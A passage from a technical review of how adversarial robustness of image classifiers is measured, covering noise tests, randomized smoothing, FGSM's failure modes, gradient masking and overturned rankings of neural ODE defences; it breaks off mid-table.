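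The relationship is too loose to rank networks that were trained differently. Training on noise increased the tolerated σ more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance to the nearest error less. A noise test and an attack would therefore rank the two kinds of network in opposite orders. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network also deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its noise results.

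One image of a panda shows how the formula can miss a nearby error. With noise at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as one breed of dog, so the formula predicts an error of that class at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to target any class found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

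Ford and colleagues also prove a bound that requires no assumption about the network. They use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a set of given probability can be. It implies that if a share μ < ½ of noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. However, the theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to an error. It gives only an upper bound on the median distance from the noisy copies, so reducing errors under noise raises the bound but doesn't necessarily raise the actual distance.

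### MNIST is the exception

The connection between noise accuracy and worst-case accuracy fails on MNIST for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy for this network and 96.9% for an ordinary one. The order reverses under adversarial attacks with ε = 0.3. AutoAttack left a version of the adversarially trained network with 88.50% accuracy, while FGSM alone reduced Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network to 6.4%. Ranking by noise accuracy would therefore put an ordinary network with almost no robust accuracy about 19 points ahead of one of the best-tested robust models.

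The adversarially trained network's thresholds, which remove any change of up to 0.3 in a black pixel, probably explain this. At σ = 0.3, about 16% of black pixels rise by more than 0.3, so dozens of background pixels in a typical image can pass the threshold at once.

Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case because thresholding makes the network far from linear. This exception matters for the neural ODE literature, which relies heavily on MNIST and on noise at least this strong.

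### Randomized smoothing turns noise results into a guarantee

There is one setting in which accuracy under noise does prove something about worst-case attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g from any existing classifier f. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

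$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[f(x+\sigma z) = c\big].$$

If f gives the most common answer with probability at least p > ½, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of g. For example, p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25 give R = 0.58. A slightly larger radius is possible if the probability of the second most common answer is also known.

The proof considers the worst classifier f that is consistent with p. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image as a 7, and an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the noisy copies too. The share of 7s falls furthest if all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p alone.

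With μ = 1 − p, this radius equals Ford and colleagues' distance, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). It is the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier and a guaranteed minimum for a smoothed classifier, whatever the shape of the error set of f.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation because p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR10 image. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy against changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5.

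### Why ordinary noise accuracy gives no guarantee

The theorem's guarantees apply to g, but papers that report noise accuracy normally attack and deploy f. Suppose f classifies every noisy image correctly, and we change its prediction at a single point right next to each clean test image. Random noise has zero probability of landing on any of those points, so noise accuracy stays at 100% and the guarantees for g don't change, but the robust accuracy of f falls to zero.

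A published noise accuracy also can't certify anything about g, because it is an average over the test set and a certificate requires a separate p for each image. With one noisy copy per image, the usual lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001. Even if every copy gets the same answer, it takes at least ten copies to raise the bound above one half and the radius above zero.

Yan and colleagues' noise-trained networks would be reasonable candidates for smoothing, because Cohen and colleagues also train f on noisy images. Clipping would not invalidate the guarantee, since it can count as the first step of f. But the guarantee would be small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ box only up to ε = R/√d. The table shows the best possible result, in which all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer:

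| Dataset | σ | Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ε | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100/255 | 1.49 | 0.053 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 20/255 | 0.30 | 1.4/255 | 8/255 |

Even perfect results at these noise levels would guarantee a robustness radius of less than a fifth of the usual ε. Taking more samples helps very little, because the radius grows extremely slowly with the number of samples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 balls, and that researchers have tried other noise distributions to certify other shapes.

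Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, add noise inside a neural ODE instead. Their network's state h follows a stochastic differential equation,

$$dh = f(h,t)\,dt + G(h,t)\,dB,$$

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and G controls the strength of the noise. Their motivating example has a one-dimensional state that grows exponentially without noise and shrinks to zero with strong enough noise, so a small perturbation of the starting point disappears too. But every starting point ends at zero in this example, including starting points that belong to different classes. Their theory concerns how perturbations behave in the long run, while a classifier reads the state at a fixed time T and has to keep the classes apart until then. High accuracy under input noise would not establish this kind of stability, and the stability alone would not guarantee a correct answer.

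### What noise accuracy is good for

Noise accuracy directly measures how well a classifier handles the kind of noise used in the test. If a camera produces roughly Gaussian noise with σ = 15/255, accuracy at that level is the relevant figure, and PGD accuracy would be a poor substitute. Misclassifying noisy images can cause problems even without an adversary.

Noise can also show that a classifier lacks robustness. If a tester limits each pixel's noise to ±ε, the noise is a very weak attack, and every image the classifier then gets wrong lowers the upper bound on its robust accuracy.

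Ford and colleagues also recommend using Gaussian noise to check whether a defence's success against attacks is real. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because attacks could not get useful gradients from them. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given an early warning.

Yan and colleagues' results for a CNN that randomly resizes and pads its input show the same warning sign. On MNIST, the defence raised accuracy under PGD-0.3 from 0.0% to 55.5% but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise at σ = 100 from 98.7% to 95.3%. On SVHN, it raised accuracy under PGD-5/255 from 14.0% to 64.5% but lowered accuracy under noise from 90.6% to 84.9%. Ford and colleagues list random resizing and padding among the defences that have failed, so the large gains under PGD probably don't reflect real improvements in robust accuracy.

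A robust model can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is less accurate under noise than an ordinary network, but its robustness at ε = 0.3 has held up against much stronger attacks. A defence that helps against PGD but not against noise therefore needs to be tested with further attacks before anyone accepts or rejects it.

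## How FGSM misses errors that exist

Unlike Gaussian noise, FGSM uses the network's gradient to look for errors. But it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and tests a single perturbed image. It can miss an error that lies closer than its full step or in a different direction, and it fails if the computer can't calculate a usable gradient. Any network can have these problems by accident, and training on FGSM images tends to create them.

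### A step that goes too far

Suppose an attack can change only one pixel, by an amount δ, and there are only two classes. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so that the network is right when m is positive, and let

$$m(\delta) = 100\,(\delta-0.1)(\delta-0.2).$$

The original image has a margin of 2, and the network classifies it correctly with probability 0.88. Between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 the margin is negative, so the network is wrong. The loss is log(1 + e^{−m}), which rises with a slope of about 3.6 at δ = 0, so FGSM increases the pixel by ε:

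| ε | Loss predicted by the slope | Actual loss after FGSM | Answer after FGSM | Error within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.39 | right | no |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.83 | wrong | yes |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.13 | right | yes |

At ε = 0.3, FGSM jumps over the whole error region and lands at a point with the same loss as the original image. PGD with steps of 0.01 enters the region after eleven steps and stays near δ = 0.15, where the loss is highest.

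This image has an error within the budget for every ε above 0.1, but FGSM finds one only when ε is between 0.1 and 0.2. If a test set has enough images like this, accuracy under FGSM rises as ε grows. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured such a rise on an ordinary ImageNet network in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their attack takes one step, like FGSM, but towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. Accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. Robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so the larger step missed errors on at least 2.3% of the 50,000 test images. When the same attack took many small steps, accuracy was only 1.8% at ε = 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255.

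A second-order approximation shows why large steps are risky:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

H contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how the gradient changes with the input. FGSM ignores the last term, which can be as large as ½λε²d, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value and d is the number of pixel values. FGSM predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁, so doubling ε doubles the predicted rise but quadruples the possible error. The factor ε²d is the squared length of the step, which is about 71 for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 3 for CIFAR10 at 8/255. With the same curvature, FGSM's approximation could therefore be more than twenty times as far off at the usual MNIST budget as at the CIFAR10 one.

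Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the box. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The scores of these networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so second derivatives don't fully describe them. In experiments on these networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the linear approximation was still better for shorter perturbations.

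Because the loss is curved, errors can also lie in directions that FGSM never tries. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, so the straight-line approximation predicts that they lower the loss. In the examples they plotted, FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster than PGD close to the original image, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the box.

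### Gradients that vanish

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But computers store numbers with limited precision. If the network gives class k the score z_k and the probability p_k, and y is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

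Following the first term lowers the correct score, and following the others raises the wrong scores. If the correct score leads all the others by M, the weights 1 − p_y and p_k are roughly e^{−M} or smaller. In 32-bit floating point, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once M exceeds about 17. The first term then becomes zero, and FGSM follows only the terms that raise the wrong scores. Once M exceeds about 104, the wrong probabilities also round to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and the test counts this as a correct answer under attack.

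Multiplying a network's scores by 1,000 is enough to produce this failure. The highest score still belongs to the same class for every possible image, so the network makes the same errors as before and its robust accuracy does not change. But a lead of 0.2 becomes a lead of 200, and FGSM leaves nearly every correctly classified image unchanged. Accuracy under FGSM therefore rises almost to the accuracy without an attack.

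A published defence that protected networks by saturating them had a similar problem. Saturation pushes a network's units into a range where the output hardly responds to the input. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, showed that attacks on these networks failed because of numerical limits in the gradient computation. They made the attack work on the saturated ReLU networks by scaling down the activations of the last layer.

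Numerical errors can also weaken attacks on networks that were not deliberately saturated. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) attributes the resulting overestimates of robustness to rounding and to underflow, where a number becomes too small to store. Yu proposes a loss function with a scaling factor chosen to minimise these errors. On MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using this loss were stronger than attacks using the usual cross-entropy.

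### Operations that hide the gradient

In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though misclassified images exist within the budget. Saturation is one form, and operations without a useful derivative cause another. For example, if a network first turns every pixel into 0 or 1 by thresholding at 0.5, a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, although a larger change could flip the pixel and change the predicted class.

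Gradient masking can occur together with real robustness. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used repeated FGSM steps to attack an ordinary convolutional network whose MNIST inputs were thresholded at 0.5. Its error rate was at most 11.4%. Part of this robustness is real. They found that only 6% of the pixels in an average MNIST image lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so an attack with ε = 0.3 can push at most about 47 of the 784 pixels across the threshold. But thresholding also blocks gradients, so the true error rate could be higher.

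A network that randomly resizes its input or adds noise to it hides the gradient in another way, because FGSM computes the gradient for one random draw and the network then classifies the image with another. Suppose the random variation in each pixel's gradient is ten times as large as the gradient's average. One draw then gives the right sign only 54% of the time, and if all pixels matter equally, FGSM raises the average loss by 8% as much as it would with correct signs. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws makes 84% of the signs correct and increases that 8% to 68%.

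Very long computations can mask gradients too, because the gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or grow very large. Adaptive ODE solvers, which adjust their step size as they run, can also make a neural ODE's gradients unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

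Masking can be hard to recognise even for specialists. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that a more recent defence, which combines a network's intermediate results at several noisy image resolutions, masks gradients and is not robust. The defence had withstood several state-of-the-art attacks, and the perturbations computed from its gradients looked like the attacker's target class, which seemed to show that the gradients were informative.

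### Perturbations that give away the label

Training on FGSM images can teach a network to recognise the attack. FGSM computes the loss from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, FGSM subtracts ε·sign(w) from every image of the positive class and adds it to every image of the negative class. A network that learns to detect these two patterns can classify the perturbed images without recognising what they show.

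Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. They trained one network on FGSM images and another on images from their one-step attack towards the least likely class, which does not use the correct label. They tested each network with the attack from its own training:

| Attack used for training and testing | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
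|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was 12 percentage points more accurate on images attacked with ε = 8/255 than on clean ones. This gain disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more and are harder for the network to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend against testing robustness with FGSM in its usual form, and suggest replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction.

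Label leaking is less obvious on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images. At ε = 0.3, it classified 79 of the 10,000 test images correctly only when FGSM used the true label. The attack caused many more than 79 errors, so the network's accuracy stayed below its accuracy on clean images.

Preventing label leaking isn't enough to make one-step training work. In another experiment, a network trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack kept 74.5% accuracy under that attack at ε = 8/255. When the attack took many small steps, accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of an ordinary network.

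### Training can weaken the attack

Training on FGSM images adjusts the network weights θ to minimise the average of L_θ(x + δ_FGSM(θ)). The perturbation is written as a function of θ because FGSM computes it from the current network. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this loss can be low for two different reasons. The network may be robust, so that no perturbation in the box raises the loss much, or its gradient may point in a harmless direction, so that FGSM produces weak perturbations although strong ones exist. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum, and the training loss alone doesn't show which of the two has been reached.

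Some of the evidence comes from an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so saturation does not explain why the attack was weak. Plots of the loss showed sharp bends very close to the images, where the gradient points in a misleading direction.

To avoid these bends, Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel up or down at random by half of ε. They then computed one gradient and used the other half of ε for the attack step. At ε = 16/256, this raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step.

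Images computed on a different, undefended network also caused more errors than the one-step attack on the network itself (36.3% against 26.6%). An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the gap is another sign that the network's gradients point the attack in a poor direction.

On MNIST, the same problem reversed a ranking. Tramèr and colleagues trained several networks on FGSM images with ε = 0.3, using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. Two of them differed only in input dropout, which blanks out random pixels during training. Their error rates correspond to these accuracies:

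| FGSM-trained MNIST network | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| With input dropout | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Without input dropout | 95.7% | 59.4% |

The network without dropout scores 7 points higher than the network with dropout under FGSM, but almost 30 points lower when a random step is added before FGSM. FGSM's perturbations on the network without dropout reached only 1% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached, compared with 8% on the network with dropout. The network without dropout therefore scored higher under FGSM because it made the attack weaker. Even the 88.9% accuracy could fall a long way under a stronger attack. Another MNIST network, which Tramèr and colleagues trained on the randomised attack, kept over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

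### FGSM and PGD on the same CIFAR10 networks

Mądry and colleagues compared three kinds of training on CIFAR10, using networks of two sizes. All attacks in the table use ε = 8/255, and PGD takes 20 steps.

| Training | Network | No attack | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Clean images | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
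| FGSM images | simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM images | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| PGD images | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained networks are about 39 percentage points more accurate than the PGD-trained ones. Under PGD, the FGSM-trained networks fall to zero accuracy, while the PGD-trained networks keep more than 40%. Anyone who tested only with FGSM would have recommended the least robust networks in the table.

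Both FGSM-trained networks are more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, which suggests label leaking. Adding a random step before FGSM hardly changes their accuracy, although it was very effective against the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues tested. High accuracy under FGSM, with or without the random step, therefore doesn't rule out gradient masking.

Mądry and colleagues found the same failure on MNIST at ε = 0.3. An FGSM-trained network had 92.9% accuracy on clean images, 99.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. FGSM images computed on this network reduced the accuracy of a second copy, trained the same way from a different random start, to 62.0%, so the training protected much less against perturbations computed on another copy. Mądry and colleagues note that training on FGSM can still be reasonable for smaller ε, because the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM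 and PGD to find similar perturbations.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM images may become robust and then lose its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called this catastrophic overfitting. They found that starting FGSM from the original image instead of a random point, or using too large a step, made it more likely. The learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also mattered. They could keep some of the robustness by regularly measuring accuracy under PGD on a few training images and stopping training when that accuracy collapsed.

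Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such collapse on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, these test results changed abruptly:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. It is 1 if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the box, and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Before the collapse, FGSM accuracy was close to PGD accuracy because the gradient at the image was a good guide to the rest of the box. After the collapse, FGSM accuracy had doubled, but only because that gradient was no longer a useful guide.

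The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small pixel noise, so a slight change to the image switched many units on or off and changed the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

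Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that it also makes them shorter on average, which improves the linear approximation. For ε = 8/255, the recommended random start gives perturbations about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, training with that smaller step and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with a random start. The random start only prevented the failure at smaller ε, and PGD accuracy still fell to 0% at ε = 10/255. *Make Some Noise* (2022) instead treats the noise as data augmentation and allows it to be larger than ε.

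Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that networks almost completely forget features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers an explanation that resembles label leaking, comparing the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular answer.

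Pan (2026) studied how the weights change during a collapse on CIFAR10 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Within 100 training batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved gradually from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the way, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Training on FGSM therefore does almost nothing to move the network back to the robust weights, as we would expect if the training loss is similar for a robust network and one that only resists a weak attack.

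A short PGD attack can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed that the network was no longer robust. Three such steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting point, which is less than the budget of 8/255. Pan also attributes the failure to gradient masking.

Whether a training run collapses can depend on the random seed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an FGSM-trained control network collapsed with one of three seeds. A more elaborate one-step method that Pan tested collapsed in half of its CIFAR10 runs. If researchers train two architectures on FGSM images, one may therefore beat the other under PGD only because its run did not collapse.

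### The FGSM-trained neural ODEs

Yan and colleagues also trained their MNIST networks on FGSM images with ε = 0.3. These are the accuracies:

| MNIST test | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-0.3 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| PGD-0.3 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| FGSM-0.5 | 21.1% | 36.0% | 66.5% |
| Noise, σ = 100/255 | 58.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |

Under FGSM-0.3, the three networks are within 0.7 points of each other and all look almost perfectly robust. PGD with the same perturbation limit finds errors on most of the images for the CNN and ODENet. On the CNN, FGSM missed errors on at least 93% of the images counted. The CNN and ODENet both show the usual result of training on FGSM. ODENet leads the CNN by 7 points under PGD, but both have little robust accuracy.

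TisODE's 78.9% is much more impressive, but it also comes from a single attack. Yan and colleagues do not state how many steps PGD took or give standard deviations for this experiment. TisODE's extra penalty may have prevented a collapse, this training run may have avoided one by chance, or TisODE's gradients may mislead PGD as well as FGSM.

Two of their other results call for caution. When they trained the networks on noisy images instead, TisODE scored 13.2% under PGD-0.3 and ODENet 13.0%, so without FGSM training TisODE had almost no advantage at this budget. TisODE also scored 66.5% under FGSM-0.5, far above the limit of about 11% that the uniform grey image sets for any MNIST classifier at that budget. FGSM therefore missed errors on more than half of the images, which suggests that TisODE's gradients are a poor guide to its errors, at least over large distances. PGD takes smaller steps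 and may work better with such gradients, but it also relies on them. Attacks that don't use gradients, and several more training runs, would show how much of the 78.9% reflects real robustness.

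## Published rankings that a stronger attack overturned

Papers that rank networks by their accuracy under a single attack rely on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. The researchers ran the same attack, with the same settings, on every network.
2. The attack came equally close to the worst case on every network.
3. Therefore the network with the highest attacked accuracy also has the highest robust accuracy.

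A paper can establish the first statement by listing its attack settings. The second is an assumption that researchers rarely test, although the conclusion depends on it. Write A for a network's attacked accuracy, R for its robust accuracy and g = A − R for the gap, which is the share of test images whose errors the attack missed. For two networks,

$$R_1 - R_2 = (A_1 - A_2) - (g_1 - g_2).$$

Network 1 is more robust than network 2 as long as its lead under the attack is larger than g₁ − g₂, where g is the gap between a network's accuracy under the attack, A, and its robust accuracy, R. But the attack measures only A, which is an upper bound on R, so the gaps are unknown. If two networks score 60% and 45%, their robust accuracies could be 5% and 40%, or 60% and 0%. A score determines robust accuracy by itself only when it is zero, because robust accuracy is then zero too and no other network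 can be less robust.

Using the same attack settings on every model does not make the gaps equal, because FGSM and PGD depend on the gradient of the network under attack. The problem gets worse when a researcher tries ten designs and publishes the one with the highest attacked accuracy, because this favours a large gap g as much as a high robust accuracy R. If all ten have almost no robust accuracy, as is usual after training on clean images alone, the researcher mainly picks the design on which the attack works worst.

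### A neural ODE that seemed to beat adversarial training

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a neural ODE that seemed more robust than adversarially trained networks, although they had trained it only on clean images. After testing it with other attacks, they concluded that most of the robustness was not real (*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*).

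Their network, SONet, splits the state into two parts, x and z, which drive each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s(-W^{\top}z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = s(Wx - \gamma z).$$

W is a matrix of weights, s is the activation function and γ is a small damping constant. Without s and γ, the squared length of the combined state changes at the rate 2x·(−Wᵀz) + 2z·(Wx), which is zero. The equation then only rotates the state, which preserves the distance between any two states, so a small perturbation stays small.

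Under Huang and colleagues' stability theorem for the full equation with positive γ, a sufficiently small change to the input causes only a small change to the output, however long the equation runs. But the theorem doesn't show that every change within the attack budget is small enough, and the experiments set γ to zero unless stated otherwise.

They compared SONet with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for answering differently on a clean image and its attacked version. They also tested SOBlock, which uses the stabilised equation only in the first layer of an otherwise ordinary residual network. These are the CIFAR10 accuracies, in percent, of the larger version of each network at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255:

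| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36 | 91.57 | 76.29 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62 | 62.35 | 45.24 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25 | 55.43 | 44.70 |
| SPSA | 15.10 | 11.68 | 65.97 |
| CW | 11.20 | 0 | 39.77 |

SONet is 16 points more accurate than TRADES under 20-step PGD and 13 points more accurate on clean images. Under the CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, SONet is 29 points less accurate than TRADES. CW uses the difference between the class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. SONet also falls behind TRADES under SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss by evaluating the network at random points near the image, so it doesn't need the network's own gradient.

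Running PGD for longer would have corrected only one of the two rankings. After 1,000 steps, SONet falls well behind TRADES, but SOBlock still leads TRADES by 11 points. CW makes SOBlock misclassify every test image, which reduces its robust accuracy to zero, so TRADES cannot be worse.

We have only upper bounds on robust accuracy for SONet and TRADES, 11.20% and 39.77% respectively. TRADES is very probably more robust, because its accuracy varied by less than 6 points between PGD and CW, while SONet's fell by 50. SPSA also ranks TRADES higher, but it overstates the robust accuracy of TRADES by at least 26 points and that of SONet by at least 4. A correct ranking is therefore not evidence that the attack was equally strong on both networks.

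### How adaptive step sizes disturb the gradient

SONet solves its equation with Dopri5, a solver that chooses its own step lengths. At each step, Dopri5 computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of the next state. It divides their difference by a tolerance to get an error measure, err. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step, and otherwise it repeats the step with a shorter length. The length it tries next is

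$$h_{\text{new}} = h\cdot\min\Big(10,\ \max\big(0.9\,\mathrm{err}^{-1/5},\ 0.2\big)\Big),$$

where 0.9 is a typical safety factor and the other two numbers limit how fast the length can grow or shrink.

The step lengths depend on the image because changing a pixel changes the state, which changes the solver's error estimate and moves the times at which it evaluates the equation. Huang and colleagues recorded these times for a plain neural ODE during a PGD attack. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver took two steps, and the boundary between them moved from t = 0.262 after one PGD iteration to 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, it took three steps after 100 iterations and four after 1,000. When the number of steps changes, the output can jump, which a gradient cannot describe.

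To test whether the solver was responsible for the high accuracy, they trained networks with different solvers and attacked them with PGD at the same budget. SOBlock is based on a larger residual network here than in the comparison with TRADES. The accuracies are again percentages:

| Solver | SOBlock, no attack | SOBlock, PGD-20 | Plain neural ODE, no attack | Plain neural ODE, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
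| Euler, fixed step | 94.41 | 0 | 87.04 | 0 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 92.06 | 0 | 87.78 | 0 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 87.41 | 42.69 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 87.54 | 36.19 |

Clean accuracy hardly depends on the solver, but accuracy under PGD falls to zero when the step is fixed. SOBlock with two other adaptive solvers kept 58% to 67% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Together with the CW and SPSA results, this is strong evidence that adaptive solvers make PGD overestimate robustness. The fixed-step solvers used a step length of 1 and so did less computation than Dopri5, which makes the comparison imperfect. Extra computation might have made the networks harder to fool, but it would not explain why CW succeeds where PGD fails.

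Huang and colleagues also argue that a larger tolerance shifts the steps more and so hides the gradient better, but their evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy under PGD rises consistently with the tolerance for only one of the three adaptive solvers, Dopri5. The largest shift they recorded, from 0.827 to 0.789, occurred at the middle tolerance of 0.01.

None of this explains the results of Yan and colleagues, who used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. But a fixed step doesn't make a network robust either. The plain neural ODE in the table that used Euler's method fell to zero accuracy under PGD, while Yan and colleagues' ODENet kept 31.2% under FGSM at about the same ε. ODENet might do better under PGD because the two networks differ, but its FGSM result gives little reason to expect that.

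Gusak, Daulbaev and colleagues point out in *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) that Yan and colleagues did not examine how robustness depends on the solver. Gusak's group trained the same MNIST architecture with fixed-step solvers that differ in a single parameter, and found that accuracy under PGD varied with that parameter.

Their PGD attack had a budget of 0.3 but took only seven steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.055. If the attack started from the original image, it used less than a fifth of that budget. The solvers may therefore differ in robustness, or only in how quickly the loss rises near the image.

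Gusak and colleagues also tried changing the solver at random during training. On CIFAR10 at ε = 2/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 31.81% to 32.78%. The standard errors were 1.03 and 0.65 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Zubov-Net under FGSM and AutoAttack

*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* introduces Zubov-Net, a more recent neural ODE that shows an even larger gap between weak and strong attacks. Zubov-Net gives each class a resting point and a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point and should fall as the state approaches it. The network chooses the class whose function is lowest at the final state. Training is meant to give each class a large, separate region from which states flow to that class's resting point, so that a slightly perturbed image still ends up in the right class.

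The paper compares Zubov-Net with several other networks, including an undefended ResNet-18 and FxTS-Net, an earlier stabilised neural ODE. It uses one-step FGSM and several attacks with ten steps of length ε/8. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats small FGSM steps, and Jitter is another iterative attack. These are some of the CIFAR10 accuracies, in percent:

| Attack | ε | ResNet-18 | FxTS-Net | Zubov-Net |
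|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 39.66 | 49.79 | 56.83 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 52.48 | 56.36 | 59.94 |
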